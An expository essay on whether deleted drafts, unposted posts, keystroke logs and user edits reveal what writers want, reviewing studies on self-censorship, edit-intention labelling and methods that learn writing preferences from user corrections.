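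The deletion matters much more in the bottom row. Suppose half of those who don't want the post would type the line, and a fifth of those who typed it would delete it. Among everyone else, 40% would type it, and three quarters of those would delete it. Typing the line would then raise the probability that Mara doesn't want the post to 56%, and deleting it would lower that probability to 25%. An assistant that saved the words but not the deletion would stay at 56%.

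An assistant that doesn't know which assumption is right can average over them. If it considers all three equally likely, the posterior is 50%, the same as the prior. If it considers softening three times as likely as either of the others, the posterior is 59%. To do much better, it would need to know how often people delete text for each reason. No study has measured the probabilities in the table, but several have examined what people hold back or remove.

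### Text that people type but don't post

*Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013), the largest study of unposted text, covers 3.9 million English-speaking users in the US and UK over 17 days in July 2012. Facebook's web page registered when a user typed at least five characters into the box for a post or comment. If the user didn't share the text within ten minutes, the study counted it as censored. The page sent Facebook only a yes-or-no value, without the words or keystrokes.

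By this measure, 71% of users censored themselves at least once. They held back 33% of potential posts and 13% of potential comments.

The term "self-censorship" suggests a motive, which the measure cannot detect. Someone who began a birthday greeting, answered the door and forgot about it counts the same as someone who decided against posting a political rant. Someone who posted the text after 11 minutes also counts, which Das and Kramer defend by calling the delay temporary censorship. They acknowledge that false positives probably inflate the rates. The measure also misses some real cases. A user who deleted one sentence and posted another a moment later, as Mara did, would presumably not count.

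The Facebook data don't show why users censored themselves, but later researchers have sometimes added a motive. *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly, 2022) cites the 71% as the share of users who censor themselves "to avoid regrettable communications".

The data offer some indirect evidence that the audience matters. Users held back 34% of status updates, which any of their friends might read, but only 25% of posts on a particular friend's page. Das and Kramer had predicted this because they thought people are more cautious when they can't tell who will read something. However, the highest rate, 38%, was for posts to groups, whose members are known. Das and Kramer suggest that people doubted whether their posts were relevant enough to the group, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. They had also expected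 people who used Facebook's tools for choosing an audience to hold back less, but those who belonged to more groups or made more lists of friends held back more.

Das and Kramer cite an earlier diary study in which 18 Facebook users gave their reasons for not posting. They held back to avoid starting or prolonging an argument, offending or boring anyone, or posting something that didn't fit how they presented themselves. Sometimes posting was just inconvenient, for instance on a phone. Someone who keeps quiet to avoid an argument still holds the opinion, so on this evidence unposted text often expresses what the writer thinks. But the study covered anything people had thought about posting, whether or not they had typed it.

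### Messages that people never send

For *The Words That Can't Be Shared*, Yin and Xiao (2026) interviewed 20 people about messages they had written to friends, partners, relatives or teachers and never sent. Most had intended to send them at first. They held back because they feared the other person's reaction, didn't want to seem vulnerable or angry, or thought the message might damage the relationship. One participant said nothing to a close friend for fear of making things "weird".

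These people wanted to say something but also wanted to avoid what might follow. A learner that took either the message or the silence as their real preference would ignore one of those wants. Their silence could also rest on a mistake. One participant had written to an ex believing he wouldn't care, and realised after meeting him again that the letter would have made him cry.

Others wrote to change how they felt. When one woman was angry with her husband, she would spend about five minutes typing a message that listed everything he had done, but not send it. She went back to it later. Writing also reminded her of his empathy and why she was with him. An assistant that read only the list might conclude that she was unhappy in her marriage, when she was writing it to calm down. Another participant wrote after a breakup to free herself from what she was feeling. In such cases, the text may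 record a feeling that writing helped to end.

Where people wrote also hinted at whether they meant to send the message. Those who were determined to send it typed straight into the message box. Twelve of the 20 described writing somewhere else, nearly always in a note-taking app, because it was private and they couldn't press "send" by accident. If Mara had typed her refusal in a notes app, she would probably have been less sure from the start that she would send it, and a system that monitored only her email would never have seen the draft.

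Yin and Xiao chose people who had experience of unsent messages, and 16 of the 20 were women, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is. Most of the messages were also about painful moments in close relationships. People probably abandon many more messages for mundane reasons that they wouldn't think to volunteer for an interview about.

### Posts that people delete afterwards

Deleting a published post differs from deleting a draft because other people may have read the post and the author may have seen their replies. But published posts are much easier to collect than drafts. In *Tweets are forever*, Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013) gathered 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 users in a single week. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that Almuhimedi's team couldn't find a difference between deleted and other tweets in how often stereotypically regrettable topics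 came up, because people deleted so many tweets for such varied reasons.

Bhattacharya and colleagues first tried to filter out uninformative deletions. They collected 43 million tweets that 214,000 users posted during four weeks in August 2015. The users deleted 11% of them. At the time, Twitter didn't let people edit a tweet, so anyone who wanted to fix a typo had to delete the tweet and post it again. The researchers therefore compared each deleted tweet with the same user's next three, and classed the deletion as superficial if one of those was nearly identical. About 14% of deletions were superficial by this test. They also excluded retweets and automated tweets.

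Graduate students then read 100 of the remaining deleted tweets and 100 that users had kept. For each tweet, three students judged whether its author might regret it. A majority thought so for 16 of the deleted tweets and 6 of the kept ones. Deleted tweets were therefore more likely to look regrettable, but most didn't, even after typos had been excluded. The students saw only the text, so they couldn't have known that a tweet was a lie or that its author had since changed their mind.

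The same figures suggest that a learner shouldn't assume people endorse every post they leave up. In the cleaned data, users deleted about 7% of their tweets. If 16% of those and 6% of the rest looked regrettable, users deleted only about one in six of the regrettable-looking tweets. This is a rough estimate from a small sample.

Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2013), in *I Wish I Didn't Say That!*, tested whether a program could predict which tweets people would delete, using 75 million tweets from January 2012. They scored it on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding deleted tweets without false alarms. Random guessing scored about 6. The program scored 11 when it used only the words, 12 when it used only the author's identity, and 27 when it used all the available information. Swearing made little difference. People deleted 3.7% of English tweets that contained a swear word and 3.1%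 of those that didn't.

Knowing the author was thus slightly more useful than knowing every word of the tweet. Petrović and colleagues take this to mean that some people delete tweets very often and others almost never do. People may differ in the same way when they write drafts. If Mara deletes most of her opening sentences, whatever they say, the assistant learns nothing from her deletion that it hadn't already learned from her typing.

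### What people think a deletion means

In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) surveyed 191 people in the US and Europe about whether deleting a social media post indicates that it was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its author. About 51% agreed, 25% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

The 156 participants who had deleted posts themselves mostly gave more ordinary reasons:

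| Reason | Share who had deleted a post for this reason |
|---|---|
| It was no longer relevant | 64% |
| To fix spelling, grammar or facts | 49% |
| It didn't get enough attention | 29% |
| To tidy their profile for a new relationship | 23% |
| To tidy their profile for a new job | 23% |
| It involved drugs, alcohol or sex | 12% |
| It had caused controversy or harassment | 8% |
| It was embarrassing | 6% |

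People therefore seem to read more into deletions than their own would justify, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Minaei and colleagues didn't list embarrassment as a reason, so the 6% who gave it had to write it in. Others may not have wanted to admit to it. The table also counts people rather than deletions, so someone who had removed a hundred typos and one embarrassing photograph could appear once under each reason.

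Timing may help to distinguish the reasons for a deletion. Participants estimated that 24% of their deletions came within two minutes of posting, when a typo is a likely cause, and 35% came after more than a week, when a post is more likely to be out of date. Mara's forty-second pause is less helpful, because she could have spent it softening a refusal or reconsidering one.

A language model that interprets behaviour as people usually do may treat a routine deletion as a sign that the writer was hiding something.

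### Drafts and the author's intention

Literary scholars have argued for decades over whether drafts reveal what an author intended. The question matters in practice to editors, who have to decide which version of a work to print. The editor Thomas Tanselle began a 1976 essay by describing a goal he thought scholarly editors shared, which was to discover exactly what an author wrote and "what form of his work he wished the public to have". This approach gives priority to the author's final intention. *Intentionalism*, an online introduction to the approach, notes that Tanselle also recognised initial and intermediate intentions, though editors usually pursue the final one.

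Price (2007), in *intentionality*, points out that authors have often thought more carefully about the final version than about earlier drafts, which is a good reason to treat the final version as better evidence of what they intended. But Price doubts that this reasoning works as well for writers who keep revising over decades.

By this standard, "Happy to discuss" is what Mara wanted her manager to read. But her email was only a means of dealing with the offer, whereas a finished novel is usually what the novelist was trying to produce. Mara wasn't choosing between jobs when she chose the email's wording.

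Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argue more broadly in *The Intentional Fallacy* that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. If a poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what they intended; otherwise, a critic has to look outside the poem for evidence of an intention that never took effect in it. Revision brings a poem closer to one fixed aim only in the abstract sense that the poet wanted to write a better poem. The poet may only find out what they want by rejecting what they first set out to write.

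Wimsatt and Beardsley's argument is about judging poems. They make an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention, and an email is one. They also accept studying an author's mind as a legitimate part of biography, and an assistant trying to understand Mara is closer to a biographer than to a critic. Their essay therefore doesn't rule out using her deleted sentence, but their point about revision still applies, because her aim may have changed as she wrote.

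They also discuss the philosopher Curt Ducasse's suggestion about why artists reject their early attempts. An attempt may have failed to express the artist's feelings, or it may have expressed them accurately and the artist, seeing them clearly for the first time, disowned them. Mara's sentence could have accurately stated what she wanted at that moment, and reading it could have made her stop wanting it. Both the typed sentence and the deletion would then be sincere.

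### Reading drafts as a process

Gabler (1987), in *The Text as Process and the Problem of Intentionality*, objects to editions that print one stable text and list the author's rejected wording at the back with printers' errors. A printer's error was never part of the work, but the author chose the rejected words and then chose to replace them. For Gabler, intention changes as the text changes, so editors should display the revisions and treat intention as "a textual force to be studied". He also distinguishes acts of revision, which are events in a writer's life, from the marks they leave on paper. The marks are evidence of the acts but don't record everything that led to them.

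Examining deleted text is close to genetic criticism, a mainly French tradition that studies how a work came into being instead of looking for its best version. Its scholars traditionally worked with crossings-out and margin notes. Word processors hide most of these, so some now ask novelists to write with keystroke logging software.

In *The Reconstruction of the Author's Movement Through the Text*, Bekius analyses the keystroke log of *Roosevelt*, a novel by the Flemish writer Gie Bogaert. The log covers 422 sessions between 2013 and 2015 and contains 277 hours of data. In one sentence, Bogaert writes that a man could get more money for his little works of art but never wants to. He first typed "niet" (not), then changed it to "nooit" (never) by placing the cursor after the "n", typing "ooit" and deleting the leftover "iet". A program that only collected deletions would record the meaningless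 fragment "iet" and miss the change from "not" to "never". Bekius had to put the keystrokes back into the sentence to identify that change.

Bogaert's log also contains deletions that reflect neither regret nor a change of mind. He typed reminders to himself into the draft and deleted each one after dealing with it. Bekius and Van Hulle, in *The twenty-first century*, trace a sentence about a tram advertising Turkey through many versions. Bogaert changed Turkey to Istanbul, then the tram to a tourist bus, reworked the grammar, specified a summer holiday, and finally cut the sentence. Someone watching him polish it would reasonably have expected him to keep it.

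Even 277 hours of keystrokes cover only part of the writing. Bogaert planned the characters and structure in a paper notebook before he started typing, and the software recorded none of that. Mara's log would have the same gap if she had made up her mind on the bus home.

Bogaert agreed to the logging, but whether an assistant may use text that a person deleted is a separate question. Knowing about the logging can also change what people type. In The Writing Platform's *How To Wallpaper a Dungeon*, a novelist who wrote with logging software describes looking up a spelling on another computer to keep the mistake out of the record. Later the novelist relaxed, and even wanted the mistakes to show. If Mara knew that her assistant learned from her deletions, she might compose difficult sentences in her head, or type things for the assistant to find.

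Keystrokes are most informative about the order of events. Bekius and Van Hulle illustrate this with "Mondini", a story by David Troch about a man who has lost his partner and daughter while fleeing drought and heat. The second paragraph describes how people used to flirt and share cigarettes. The tenth describes the man's memories of his partner, Evelina, and the finished story makes clear that the second paragraph was about how the couple met. Troch made this connection explicit on 27 August 2020.

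Judging by the log, he seems to have thought of the connection eight days earlier. On 19 August he added Evelina's name to a sentence about her going out to buy cigarettes. He then moved the cursor straight back to the second paragraph and added that people "shared a cigarette" and "winked at each other". Saved drafts would have contained both changes but not their order, which is the evidence that links them.

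Yet Bekius and Van Hulle can't say what Troch had in mind. He may have wanted to turn the general description into a private memory. He may have remembered that Evelina smoked and added the cigarette because smoking, too, belonged to the past. Or he may have thought of making the description personal only as he reread the sentence. All three would have produced the same keystrokes in the same order.

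## How accurately can the purpose of a revision be read from its record?

Bekius and Van Hulle examined a few changes to one story by hand and still couldn't say what Troch intended. An assistant would have to interpret thousands of changes automatically. Some researchers use the timing of key presses to infer whether a writer is planning, drafting or reviewing. Others compare versions of a text and label each change with an edit intention, the writer's purpose in making it, such as correcting grammar or clarifying a sentence.

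### From key presses to writing processes

Many keystroke logs record cursor and mouse movements as well as timed key presses. Researchers usually divide the log at long pauses and call the typing between two pauses a burst. How long a pause has to be is a matter of judgement. In *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution*, Lo Sardo, Gravino and colleagues (2023) mention work on online chat that treats gaps of little more than a second as meaningful. They also warn that key presses are often too fine-grained to connect with a writer's thinking without other evidence.

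Some researchers rewrite the log in S-notation, which, as Hermsen and Franklin explain in *Realizing a New Research Agenda for Writing-to-Learn*, shows the order, range and structure of a writer's revisions. A numbered bar marks each point where the writer broke off to revise. Square brackets enclose deleted text and curly brackets enclose insertions, each with the number of the break that came before the change. Mara's email would look like this:

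[I would rather not take the post|₁]¹ Happy to discuss

The notation preserves the order of events but leaves out the forty seconds.

Researchers need a theory of writing to infer mental activity from pauses and deletions. Most use the one Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1981, which divides writing into planning, translating ideas into words, and reviewing. Planning includes generating ideas, organising them and setting goals, while reviewing includes evaluating and revising. Writers move back and forth between these processes constantly. Flower and Hayes studied writers by asking them to think aloud, whereas keystroke researchers try to detect the same processes from pauses and deletions.

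*IRIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a text editor that does this as people write, so that they can look back at how a text developed. It uses simple rules from earlier keystroke research:

| Pattern in the log | Inferred process |
|---|---|
| A long pause before a burst of typing | Planning |
| Fast typing with few pauses | Translating |
| More than three deletions in one stretch | Reviewing |

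These rules would probably classify Mara's forty-second pause as planning, her deletion as reviewing and "Happy to discuss" as translating. They would do so whatever she was doing during the pause. The result might also depend on how she deleted the sentence. Pressing backspace 32 times passes the threshold, but selecting the sentence and pressing delete once might not. When one of the 14 writers who tried an early version of the editor read that they had first switched from drafting to revising at "Snapshot 4", they remembered that the change was a typo.

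*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the link between deleting and reviewing. Sixteen engineers each spent 40 minutes writing a short story in Japanese. Whenever they felt stuck, they chose one of Flower and Hayes's six processes to describe what they were doing and explained the difficulty aloud. They deleted an average of 35 characters in the two minutes before reporting that they were revising, and 41 before reporting that they were generating ideas. The average was highest, at 66, before they reported evaluating what they had written, so deletion does have some connection with reviewing, but people also delete a lot while they are still working out what to write.

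The researchers then had a language model guess the process from the text and a summary of the log. It matched the writer's own answer in 54% of the 152 reports, or 79% when the six processes were merged into three. Without the log, those figures fell slightly, to 47% and 74%. But the researchers told the model in its instructions that 40% to 50% of the reports were about generating ideas, and always giving that answer would have done nearly as well on the six processes. They also included patterns they had found in the same 152 reports. A newer model might do better, but these reports cover only moments when people were stuck, and they identify a general activity rather than the reason for a particular change.

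### From two drafts to a labelled edit

Edit intentions are more specific. Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026), in *Making Revisions Understandable*, survey research on them and describe how researchers usually produce the labels:

1. Segmentation divides each version of the text into units, such as sentences.
2. Alignment matches each sentence with its counterpart in the other version.
3. Differencing finds the words that changed within each matched pair.
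4. A taxonomy supplies the list of possible intentions.
5. Annotators choose an intention for each change in a sample.
6. A classifier learns from the sample and labels the remaining changes.

Mistakes in one step carry into the next. Most alignment methods match similar sentences, and "I would rather not take the post" has no words in common with "Happy to discuss". A program would probably treat them as a deletion and an unrelated addition, so the data given to the annotators and the classifier would not show that Mara had replaced a refusal. If the program compared only saved drafts, the refusal might not appear at all.

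Differencing can also split one change into several. In *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*, Tian, Potter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a writer who changes "in a week" to "in a few weeks". A program may record this as inserting "few" and replacing "week" with "weeks". A classifier that labels these separately might call the first new information and the second a grammar correction, when the writer made both edits to give a later date. It would also count two revisions instead of one.

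Tian and colleagues tested whether programs could identify which recorded changes belonged to the same revision. They used essays that 113 students had revised after receiving feedback from an AI system. Trained annotators decided whether each pair of neighbouring changes served one purpose, and agreed 94% of the time. A simple rule, which joins two changes if there is no unchanged text between them, found 46 of the 77 pairs that belonged together in the test essays. GPT-5.5, given instructions and a few examples, found 62 but also wrongly joined about 150 others. Most of those errors broke the annotators' convention that unchanged text can't begin or end a revision. After the researchers enforced this automatically, about 30 false joins remained, but the overall score was still slightly below the simple rule's. A smaller model that they had trained on the task did best. It found 53 pairs,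 only seven more than the rule, with about as many false joins, and the test essays came from only 12 students.

Changes to neighbouring characters or words often come in clusters because they belong to the same edit. Researchers could avoid some of this clustering by treating the sentence as the smallest unit. Lo Sardo and colleagues chose the sentence for essays by 61 people because changed sentences were the least clustered. But a writer can change one sentence for two reasons, and a single label would then record only one of them. The type of change also depends on the unit. Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024), in *Re3*, point out that lengthening a sentence is an addition at the level of its parts but a modification of the sentence as a whole.

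### Why taxonomies disagree

Lan and Dragut had already complained about "too many edit intention taxonomies" in the title of *UniT*, a 2025 paper with Abdullah Aljebreen. Their survey with Zhang compares 24 taxonomies, from flat lists to three-level hierarchies. Researchers usually start from an earlier taxonomy and merge, split or rename its categories to suit their material. A taxonomy for student essays may distinguish claims from evidence, while one for Wikipedia needs categories for files and templates. Some categories have no definition or example, so annotators have to guess their boundaries. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the labels are similar.

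A taxonomy also reflects what its designers wanted to find out. In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2022) separate edits that change the meaning from edits that don't. They divide only the second group further, into fluency, clarity, coherence and style, because they wanted to improve the quality of writing. This suits their purpose, but an assistant would most need to know whether Mara corrected a slip, changed her mind or hid her opinion from her manager, and the taxonomy labels all three "meaning-changed".

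*Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (Liu and Litman, 2025) uses the same collection of 4,018 labelled edits but leaves out the hardest cases, those whose intention the annotators couldn't recognise. A classifier's score on the remaining edits may overstate how well it would do in an assistant, which would also encounter edits with no recognisable purpose.

### Five papers, recorded as they were written

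Comparing drafts misses everything a writer tries and removes between them. In *SCHOLAWRITE*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined edit intentions with detailed logging to study how people write research papers. Ten graduate students in computer science installed a browser extension that recorded their work on five papers over four months. Each time a student released a key, the extension compared the visible text with the previous version and stored the difference. After cleaning, the data contained 61,504 edits.

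Across the five papers, the students added about 119,000 words in total and deleted about 63,000, more than one for every two they added. This suggests that deletion is mostly a routine part of composing.

Two annotators examined the edits in sequence. They first marked where the student was planning, implementing the plan or revising, then divided each stretch using 15 labels. Text production (turning ideas into full sentences) accounts for 57% of the edits, followed by clarity at 12% and idea generation at 7%. Correcting scientific evidence, such as a number or an equation, accounts for less than 1%.

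The students changed activity often. Spells of text production lasted 2.2 minutes on average, and spells of improving clarity lasted 1.6 minutes. The annotators found three or more intentions in 57% of working sessions. A single label for even half an hour of work would therefore usually be wrong for part of that time.

The annotators' rules don't settle how to label Mara's deletion. Adding and removing words while completing a sentence counts as text production. Changes to a finished sentence count as revision, which suggests that Mara was revising. But edits that change the meaning count as implementation, which suggests that she was still drafting. Neither answer would help an assistant decide whether she wants the post.

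### Predicting the next intention

Le and colleagues also tested whether models could predict what a student would do next. They scored the predictions with weighted F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of each label's cases that it finds, and gives common labels more weight. A perfect score is 1. GPT-5 scored 0.41 without training on the data. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, scored 0.04 before training and 0.64 after.

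GPT-5's score is no better than a program would achieve by always predicting text production. If 57.4% of the test edits were text production, as in the full data, that program would be right 57.4% of the time and would find every text production edit. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.574 / 1.574, or about 0.73, for text production and zero for every other label. Its frequency-weighted F1 would be 0.574 × 0.73, or about 0.42.

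BERT clearly learned something, but its score probably overstates how well it would do with a new writer. Le and colleagues assigned edits to training and testing at random, so both sets came from the same five papers, and many test edits must have come seconds before or after a training edit. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all the edits from an essay in the same set. BERT also did much better on some labels than others, scoring 0.83 for planning sections but only 0.13 for correcting grammar.

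Predicting the next intention is harder than labelling a finished edit, because the model is given only the text before the change. An annotator who sees "expct" become "aspect" can tell that the student fixed an error. The model has to predict whether the student will fix the error, add a citation or carry on with the next sentence. Any of these may be reasonable, so a sensible prediction can still count as wrong. Greater ability wouldn't remove this uncertainty, although current models are much stronger than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. Even annotators, who have the easier task, reached an agreement of only 0.71 on a sample of about 1,000 edits.

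### Whose interpretation is it?

The bigger problem is that the labels record what annotators thought the writer was doing. For privacy reasons, Le and colleagues used two members of their own team as annotators, who developed the definitions together and discussed disagreements with a cognitive linguist. Their agreement shows that two people with the same training often interpret an edit the same way, but not that the student would have given the same reason.

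Two annotators can agree on the purpose of a revision and both be wrong. If Mara replaced her refusal with "Happy to discuss" because she was afraid of her manager, both might decide that she was being tactful. A classifier that learned to reproduce their labels would make the same mistake, and a test against those labels would score it as correct. Du and colleagues' data are a further step removed from the writers, because crowd workers labelled the 4,018 edits and a classifier trained on those labels then labelled a much larger collection.

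The obvious way to check a revision's purpose is to ask the writer. Lo Sardo and colleagues note that asking people to think aloud, or to describe their writing afterwards, is good for coming up with hypotheses but less suited to testing them and hard to do with large groups. Yoshida and colleagues decided that thinking aloud would be too intrusive for their study, but even their milder method, a sound played after ten seconds without typing, was disruptive. One writer said that when it rang, "I sometimes lose track of what I was thinking."

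Zhou and colleagues let 11 writers compare the editor's account of their work with their own memory of it, over several sessions. One writer looked at a graph of their edits and concluded that they had been "testing out words" more than editing. Another was working on a story about a character called Madeline. According to the program's account, they had solved two problems at once, making the science fiction understandable and giving Madeline a consistent inner logic. The writer remembered only needing a reason for Madeline to go to a birthday party. They still thought the program's version was technically right, and were encouraged that they might be a better writer than they had realised.

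It is risky to test an interpretation of a revision by asking the writer whether it is correct, because people may accept a flattering or well-worded explanation that wasn't in their minds when they made the change. It would be safer to ask for the writer's reason before offering an interpretation, and to ask soon after the edit.

Some writers explain their edits unprompted. Lan and colleagues describe datasets that include Wikipedia editors' comments on their changes, and others with authors' replies to the reviewers of their papers. These explanations are useful because they come from the people who made the changes. But they are also public, and an author who cut a paragraph because a reviewer irritated them will probably say that the cut improved the argument. Mara's private edits would have no such comments.

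None of these studies compared writers' own explanations of particular edits with labels from annotators who had not seen those explanations. A study that did would be more convincing. Le and colleagues suggest that future work could combine logs with thinking aloud or writing journals, which would make the comparison possible.

### From local purposes to what the writer wants

Even a correct label would show only an edit's local purpose. Le and colleagues label a change from "We believe that" to "We posit that" as linguistic style, but the student may have wanted to sound more authoritative, please a supervisor or match the rest of the paper. If Mara changed "Happy to discuss" to "Happy to discuss on Monday", an annotator might reasonably label the edit as clarity. She might have added the day to be helpful, or to give herself a weekend to think of a way to refuse. Lan and colleagues recommend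 that researchers link sentence-level edits to the writer's aims for the whole document, but most existing work labels each edit on its own.

The labels could still help an assistant decide what to ignore. If Mara corrects a spelling mistake, the assistant learns almost nothing about whether she wants the promotion, so it could set the correction aside, much as Bhattacharya and colleagues set aside deleted tweets that users had reposted almost unchanged. It could then concentrate on the edits that change the meaning, but it would need to distinguish between them more finely than Du and colleagues do, who put them all in a single category.

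## What can a system learn when a user corrects its draft?

Suppose Mara's assistant drafts a reply for her: "Thank you so much for this wonderful offer. I would be delighted to accept." She changes it to "Thanks for this offer. Happy to discuss" and sends it. If she had only clicked thumbs-down, the assistant would have learned that something was wrong with the draft, but not what. Her correction provides both a text she rejected and a text she preferred for the same task. One of her options is also certain, since she could have sent the draft unchanged, whereas learners that use reward-rational implicit choice usually have to guess what options the person had.

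Corrections are also cheap to collect because users make them to get a draft they can use, whereas developers usually have to pay annotators to compare a model's answers.

But the correction shows only that Mara preferred her version to the draft, not that it was the best reply she could have written. It also doesn't show why she preferred it. She changed both the tone and the answer, and she may care about only one of them in future emails. Researchers who label edit intentions try to identify the purpose of each change, while the systems below are mostly designed to reduce the corrections needed in the next draft.

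### Turning edits into descriptions

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) propose a framework called PRELUDE in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In each round, the user supplies a context, such as notes for an email. The system infers a preference and writes a draft, which the user edits. The system then receives a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, and its goal is to keep the total penalty low.

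Their algorithm, CIPHER, uses a language model to infer the preference:

1. It finds the past contexts most similar to the new one. The researchers tried using one and using five.
2. It combines the preference descriptions stored with those contexts into a single description.
3. The language model writes a draft that follows the description, and the user edits it.
4. If the edit is larger than a set tolerance, the language model describes the preference that best explains it. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.
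5. It stores the description with the new context.

After Mara's correction, CIPHER might store the description "brief, informal, noncommittal". It would use this for her next email to her manager but not necessarily for one to her sister. The language model needs no retraining, and Mara could read the descriptions and fix any that were wrong.

Gao and colleagues measure a correction by its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They count tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process, but the examples here count whole words for simplicity. Changing "Thank you so much for this wonderful offer" to "Thanks for this offer" takes one substitution and four deletions, so the distance is 5. Changing "I accept the post" to "I decline the post" reverses the meaning but has a distance of only 1. Edit distance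 is therefore a poor measure of a correction's importance. It is a rough measure of effort, and it leaves out any time Mara spends thinking.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents for each of two tasks, writing summaries and writing emails. The user's preference depended on the type of document, which the system had to work out for itself. These are the total edit distances, averaged over three runs:

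| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated after each edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, using five past contexts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails, but its drafts still needed about five times as much editing as those of a system that knew the true preference. Using one description of the user's preferences for everything made the summaries worse than not learning at all, probably because a draft that closely follows the wrong preference needs more correction than a neutral one. CIPHER's most common error was misdescribing the reason for an edit, for instance by missing that the user wanted short sentences.

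The "user" in these tests was GPT-4, which followed a written preference such as "informal, conversational, short, no closing". It first checked whether a draft satisfied the preference and rewrote the draft only if it didn't. The researchers added this check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, even those that were already fine. This simulated user has a fixed, explicit preference, isn't affected by fatigue, and edits only to satisfy that preference. The results therefore show that CIPHER can partly recover a preference when every edit expresses it, but real users' edits may not all do so.

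In a small trial, three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% of those by the system that knew the true preference. This doesn't settle the question, partly because the researchers had told the participants which preference to apply. Real requests can be much less predictable. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) tested whether language models could anticipate the changes people asked for in real chat logs, and found that some changes were inherently difficult to predict.

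### Demonstration, comparison or cost

CIPHER leaves the language model unchanged. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, examine how to retrain a model on a log of corrections, and point out that each correction can serve in three ways:

- As a **demonstration**, Mara's version is an example of what to write, and the model learns to produce texts like it.
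- As a **preference pair**, it shows that her version is better than the draft, and the model learns to favour the first over the second.
- As a **cost**, it shows how much editing the draft needed. A second model learns to predict this cost, and the first learns to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

The theory defines the best policy as the one that minimises expected editing, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Its guarantees therefore apply to the drafts people edit least, which may not be the drafts that serve them best.

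The main assumption about users is a "balance equation":

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*)

Here *q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the user turns draft *y* into *y′* in context *x*, and π\*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the best policy would write *y*. If the best policy would write "Happy to discuss" three times as often as "I accept", Mara must be three times as likely to change "I accept" to "Happy to discuss" as to do the reverse.

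The balance equation allows the user to be lazy, as long as she is equally lazy about making an edit and reversing it. But deleting text is usually easier than writing it. Suppose she likes long and short replies equally, but shortens 40% of the long ones and lengthens only 10% of the short ones. A learner that relied on the balance equation would conclude that the best policy favours short replies by four to one.

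Misra and colleagues also assume that the user turns any draft into the best response with probability at least γ. One round of editing then removes at least a fraction γ of the distance between the original model's drafts and the best policy's. If γ is 0.8, at most 20% of the distance remains, but if γ is 0.1, as much as 90% may remain. A model that learns from the edited texts as demonstrations approaches those texts, so more data can't remove the remaining distance.

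Preference pairs don't have this limit, because a half-finished correction is still better than the original draft. With enough pairs, the error can become as small as desired, provided the log covers the kinds of draft the retrained model might write. The worse the coverage, the more pairs are needed. Learning from costs doesn't require either assumption about how people edit. It works best when the cost is simple to predict and the log contains many drafts like those the best policy would write. All three guarantees also assume that the model can represent the best policy.

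No method is best in every case, so the researchers tried two ways of combining the methods. Early combination trains one model on demonstrations and preference pairs together. Late combination trains several models and chooses among them during use. The system tries each model, then increasingly favours the one whose drafts need the least editing, while still sometimes using those it has seldom tried.

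The experiments used the same two tasks, with another language model as the user. A "strong" user corrected a draft to fit every part of the preference, while a "weak" user applied only a random selection of the parts each time. The training logs contained 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. All tests used the strong user, and the table gives the average edit distance per word of the draft:

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's log | Summaries, weak user's log | Emails, strong user's log | Emails, weak user's log |
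|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early combination | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late combination | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, demonstrations from the weak user barely improved the summaries. Preference pairs worked better for the weak user, but with the strong user's summaries they were worse than no training. This may be partly because models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Both combinations were more dependable, never falling more than about 0.16 behind the best method, whereas demonstrations fell as much as 0.58 behind and preference pairs as much as 0.87.

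The researchers didn't test learning from costs because it was too hard to implement. The weak user makes the test more realistic, since real people also leave some faults uncorrected. But it skips faults at random, whereas a tired person probably skips the ones that take the most work to fix.

### Deciding what not to learn

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps someone organise a series of seminars. It proposes a plan for the day, turns the plan into actions, and drafts emails to the speakers. The organiser can edit all three. An edit to the plan, such as removing a professor from today's list, can reveal what the organiser wants done, which an edit to the wording of an email might not.

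A language model summarises each edit in a sentence or so, and the assistant uses these summaries when it writes later plans and emails. For emails, the model is instructed to learn only from changes to format and style and to ignore content, such as specific dates. The instructions for every kind of edit also include "Do not infer motives." If the user replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks" in a first email to a speaker, the model should record that change without concluding that the user dislikes formality.

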